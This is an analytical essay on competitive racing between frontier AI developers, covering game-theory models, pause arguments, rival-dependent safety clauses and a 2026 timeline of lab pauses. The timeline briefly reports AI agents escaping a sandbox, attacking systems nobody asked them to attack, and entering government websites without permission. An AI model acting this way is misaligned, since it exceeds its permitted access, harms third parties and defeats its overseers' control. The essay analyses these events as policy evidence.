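*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how rivalry reduces safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and everyone gets a payoff of 0.

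A team values winning safely at 1 and a rival winning safely at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.3, team B has 1.0, and both know this. If B lets A win, B can expect s × (1 − e), where s is A's safety level. If B overtakes A, it has to make do with a safety level just below s − 0.3, so it can expect about s − 0.3. B will stay behind only if

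s − 0.3 ≤ s × (1 − e), which means s ≤ 0.3 / e

So the most safety A can justify is its lead divided by the enmity, e. At e = 1 that is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. At e = 0.5 it is 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. At e = 0.3 or below, A can be completely safe. Halving A's lead at e = 0.5 returns the chance of disaster to 70%.

Extra teams usually make things worse because they shrink the leading team's lead. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the best team is ahead of the second best by an average of 1/3 when there are two teams and 1/6 when there are five.

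In the paper's model, knowing more about the teams' capabilities can raise the danger. With two teams, e = 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, both teams choose full safety if neither knows any capability, even its own. The average chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know both. A team that reduces safety without knowing either capability accepts a certain loss of safety for a modest chance of moving ahead. Two teams that know they are equally capable can see that a tiny cut in safety would decide the race, so each keeps cutting safety below the other's level.

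Knowing rivals' capabilities can sometimes reduce the risk. With capabilities from 0 to 1 and e = 0.5, the same equations give a 56% chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, but 42% when teams know all capabilities and the leader is as careful as its lead allows. A team with a big lead can then see that it has room to be careful. The risk is still lowest when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. These results give developers some reason to be careful about announcing their latest scores to rivals, but no reason to hide evidence about their safeguards.

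The model describes a single race with one winner, in which safety is only a disadvantage. In reality, companies release many AI systems, and customers may leave after an accident. Automated research could make the model more realistic, though, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research might turn a small lead into a decisive one.

### When cooperation becomes rational

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that competing companies tend to spend too little on safety, even when they would all be better off if everyone spent more. They list five factors that make cooperation more likely: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

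A simple calculation shows how these fit together. Let p be the chance that a rival is careful. A developer does better by being careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is what it gets if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it races while the rival is careful, and d if both race. Trust raises p, and a shared upside raises a. Low exposure means that b is not too bad, low advantage means that c is not too good, and a shared downside lowers d.

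Suppose a developer values the outcome at 8 if it and its rival are both careful, 3 if both race, 10 if only the developer races, and 0 if only the rival does. With these invented values, the developer does better by racing whatever the rival does, so even complete trust would not help. If legal liability and lost customers reduce the 10 to 7, being careful is the better choice when the rival is more than 75% likely to be careful. If the government also buys from careful companies that have fallen behind, raising the 0 to 2, that threshold drops to 50%.

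Askell and colleagues therefore want companies to do joint research, open more of their work to oversight, and reward one another for meeting standards. They also want to correct false beliefs about the race, since a company that wrongly thinks its rivals are reckless will underestimate the chance that they will cooperate.

### The argument against pausing alone

Frontier developers usually defend continuing by saying that if they paused alone, someone less careful would take the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but it is hard to hold him to this because he doesn't specify what evidence would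 change his mind.

Karnofsky made the case more fully in a 2022 essay, *Racing Through a Minefield*. He compares developers to people racing across a minefield, where anyone who steps on a mine endangers all the others. If a cautious developer falls far behind, reckless ones will get across first. If it stays near the front, it can study the safety of the strongest models, gather evidence of danger that might persuade others, and use its AI to defend against careless or hostile developers. The same concern about rivals led Anthropic to drop its 2023 promise to pause, a decision Karnofsky supports.

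Whether this argument works depends on the size of the lead. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are at most a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead can pause for six weeks and still be ahead. The argument therefore counts only against pauses longer than the lead, and a company can still take many shorter ones.

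The decision also depends on what safety work a developer could do with its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

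Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that this would be enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined attempt at an international deal. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei and Lifland may both be right about different safeguards, because repairing a filter takes far less time than alignment research.

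The decision also depends on whether rivals copy restraint. Amodei's theory of a "Race to the Top" assumes they copy some of it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in them. But rivals could copy practices that help them recruit and still ignore a long pause, which may not bring enough benefit to make up for the lost time.

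Rivals may also copy a developer's speed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself. He thinks the benefits do not justify this because Anthropic's own standards are still badly inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less influential one.

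Some rough numbers show how much this matters. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley imagines a company that gives AI an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly itself, and 60% if a rival does. He concludes that stopping alone is a bad bet. Suppose the company has a one-in-four chance of getting there first. If it stays in the race, the overall chance of a good outcome is

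0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60% = 65%

which is 5 points better than leaving. But if its presence makes everybody hurry, and that lowers every developer's chance by more than 5 points, the world would be better off if it left. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

The worst flaw in the argument for carrying on is that every company can use it. If four companies each carry on because they believe they are the most careful, at least three of them are wrong. A company that relies on this argument should be able to show evidence that its safeguards are better, preferably from an evaluator that has also seen its rivals' safeguards. It should also support rules that would let everyone slow down together, as Amodei does, because its excuse for carrying on is that it cannot stop the others.

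So the argument against an indefinite pause is fairly strong for a single company with a short lead. But it does not justify refusing short delays, or continuing when the company's own next model would probably cause a catastrophe, since the company would then be causing the disaster it hoped to prevent.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers account for rivals in their own rules in very different ways. The table compares two promises by OpenAI with those in Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy, described earlier.

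| Document | What triggers the clause | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first | Stops competing and starts helping that project |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | A rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May reduce its own safeguards, subject to conditions |
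| Anthropic's Appendix A (2026) | Anthropic is clearly ahead at the threshold for automated research, or every competitor there can show that it has contained the risk | Delays until it can show the same |

The Charter's clause on helping a rival is the most generous. It suggests a typical trigger of "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. In Armstrong's model, a company that is happy to help a rival win has low enmity (e). But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and shares its values, and few companies would readily say that a competitor meets both conditions.

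OpenAI's Charter applies when another developer is ahead, and Anthropic's first clause applies when Anthropic is ahead. If Anthropic had a clear lead and OpenAI trusted it, OpenAI would help and Anthropic would have time to be careful. Neither clause covers a close race, which is when Armstrong's model predicts the least safety.

OpenAI's 2025 provision lets it lower its standards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions do limit OpenAI, but only the announcement is easy for outsiders to check, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the others.

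### How marginal risk can lower everyone's standards

OpenAI's provision rests on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what other developers' models would create anyway. The idea is sensible in itself. If anyone can download a model that explains how to carry out an attack, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to answer the same question, and its refusals still inconvenience honest users.

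Each company's marginal risk can be tiny while the total risk is enormous. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models without filters, and an attacker needs only one of them. Any company that withdrew its model alone would prevent nothing, so each can truthfully put its marginal risk at zero, even though together they make the attack possible.

The reasoning can also lower standards step by step. For example, company A's filter might stop 99% of dangerous requests when company B releases a similar model whose filter stops 90%. A relaxes its filter to 91%, which is still better than B's. Then company C releases a model whose filter stops 80%. B follows the same rule as A and drops to 81%, and A drops to 82%. A's filter has been better than its rivals' throughout, but it now lets through 18% of dangerous requests instead of 1%.

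OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but only if OpenAI adds up all the changes. A fixed baseline would show the total, as it does when OpenAI measures capabilities. A company could also ask what would happen if every developer in its position made the same change. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve decisions that rest heavily on marginal risk. This is useful too, though neither body can see what its counterparts at other companies are approving.

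### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for developers to pause as a group in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), written for GovAI. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work.
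4. Researchers analyse the capability and put suitable precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

In the weakest version of the scheme, pausing is voluntary and developers take part because of public pressure. In a second, they sign an agreement. In a third, one auditor tests every participant's models. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

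The scheme removes the main disadvantage of pausing alone, because rivals stop too. But a joint pause also keeps developers in their current order, so a company in second place may suspect that the leader timed a failed test to protect its lead. The scheme also rewards weak testing, since a developer that makes little effort to elicit dangerous capabilities will rarely find one and so will rarely have to announce one. And every rival learns from the notice in the third step that the capability is achievable. A shared auditor would help with the first two problems by testing everyone equally hard, and could limit the third by telling the other developers which activities to pause without explaining how the model acquired the capability.

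Antitrust law is another obstacle. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement, whatever its motive. Amodei wrote in his September essay that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026), he wants an antitrust waiver from the United States, and there is nobody in Europe to ask for one. A pause required by law would carry much less legal risk for the companies, because they would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal with one another.

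Participants also need to know whether the others have stopped. An inspector inside a company could notice a large training run, because it occupies a great deal of computing power for weeks. Researchers testing a better algorithm on a few chips are much harder to spot, and a company could describe forbidden work as safety research. Amodei considers evaluators with employee-level access the key to checking any promise about pace. METR now has such access at Anthropic, but a joint pause would need similar access at every important developer, including those in China.

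### From June to November 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026) argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if AI began to build its successors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes this more strongly, as a call for the leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. It also notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidential papers for a share sale days earlier. The timing is somewhat suspicious, but companies preparing to sell shares do not usually gain by suggesting that their main activity should stop.

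OpenAI was the first of the two to slow down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. By 11 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a joint voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with that kind of shortage has less to lose from a pause, though safety may still have been OpenAI's main reason for considering one.

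Amodei published his September essay at about the same time. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about pace. The first was that AI was now speeding up AI research, which METR's later investigation at Anthropic confirmed. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed placing evaluators inside every frontier company, coordinating among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic only to the evaluators, and stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

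Altman quickly promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted the new focus on safety would have downsides but thought it would be worth it. Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress.

OpenAI then delayed both training and a release within about a week. It paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without permission. On 28 September it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding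 unauthorised behaviour. These decisions show that a leading company can delay a product while competing with rivals. But OpenAI paused training after failures had occurred, so the pauses are weaker evidence that a company will slow down before anything goes wrong.

Criticism of Anthropic grew as its share sale approached. On 18 November, the day before trading began, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and quietly weakening its promises. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *AISN #86* that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, led the effort. The Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, publicised the statement, and two of the institute's co-founders signed it. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories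 within a week.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, calls on Anthropic to immediately stop its drive towards self-improving AI and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop as well. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, calls Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies on this point. The signatories agree more about Anthropic than about what should happen next. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who wants development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for campaigning to speed it up.

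Anthropic's own filings document the contrast between its warnings and its pace. Tegmark's comparison is harder to support, because Anthropic has let outsiders measure the speed of its research in far more detail than its rivals have, and a company that discloses less may be going just as fast.

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading. News reports differ on what the company had delayed. Eadicicco wrote in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan described both a delay in training and a pause in release in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). An early version of Lotz's Axios story, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), listed "pausing model launches" among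 the steps Anthropic had taken, but the updated version omits that phrase.

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. In the essay's paragraph on the delay, which StanislavKrym quotes in full, Amodei mentions only pretraining, so the delay in training is certain but a separate pause in releases is not. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

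One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one generation of models and was presenting the normal gap before the next as a sacrifice. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. METR's staff inside the company could help settle this by reporting whether the training run had been ready to start in November. The evidence that Anthropic is taking safety work more seriously is stronger. Nolan reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

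Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would set this period at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland used his group's forecasting model to estimate what each measure would achieve.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate of the delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
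| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over the research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
| 60-to-90-day wait required by law from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

The estimate for the pretraining delay is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low and stresses how uncertain the figures for the legal waiting period are. The estimates measure only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its next model from theft, the delay could be worth much more than two or three days. The comparison still suggests that a developer worried about automated research should limit how it uses its models, since delaying one training run does little.

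Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, though other news may have contributed. If investors continue to tolerate delays, the usual claim that competition prevents developers from delaying will be harder to believe.

OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The speed of the reply, like Altman's earlier promise about evaluators, supports Amodei's view that companies copy one another's public commitments. It is not yet evidence that they copy expensive delays, because OpenAI had paused its own training months before Anthropic did, for its own reasons.
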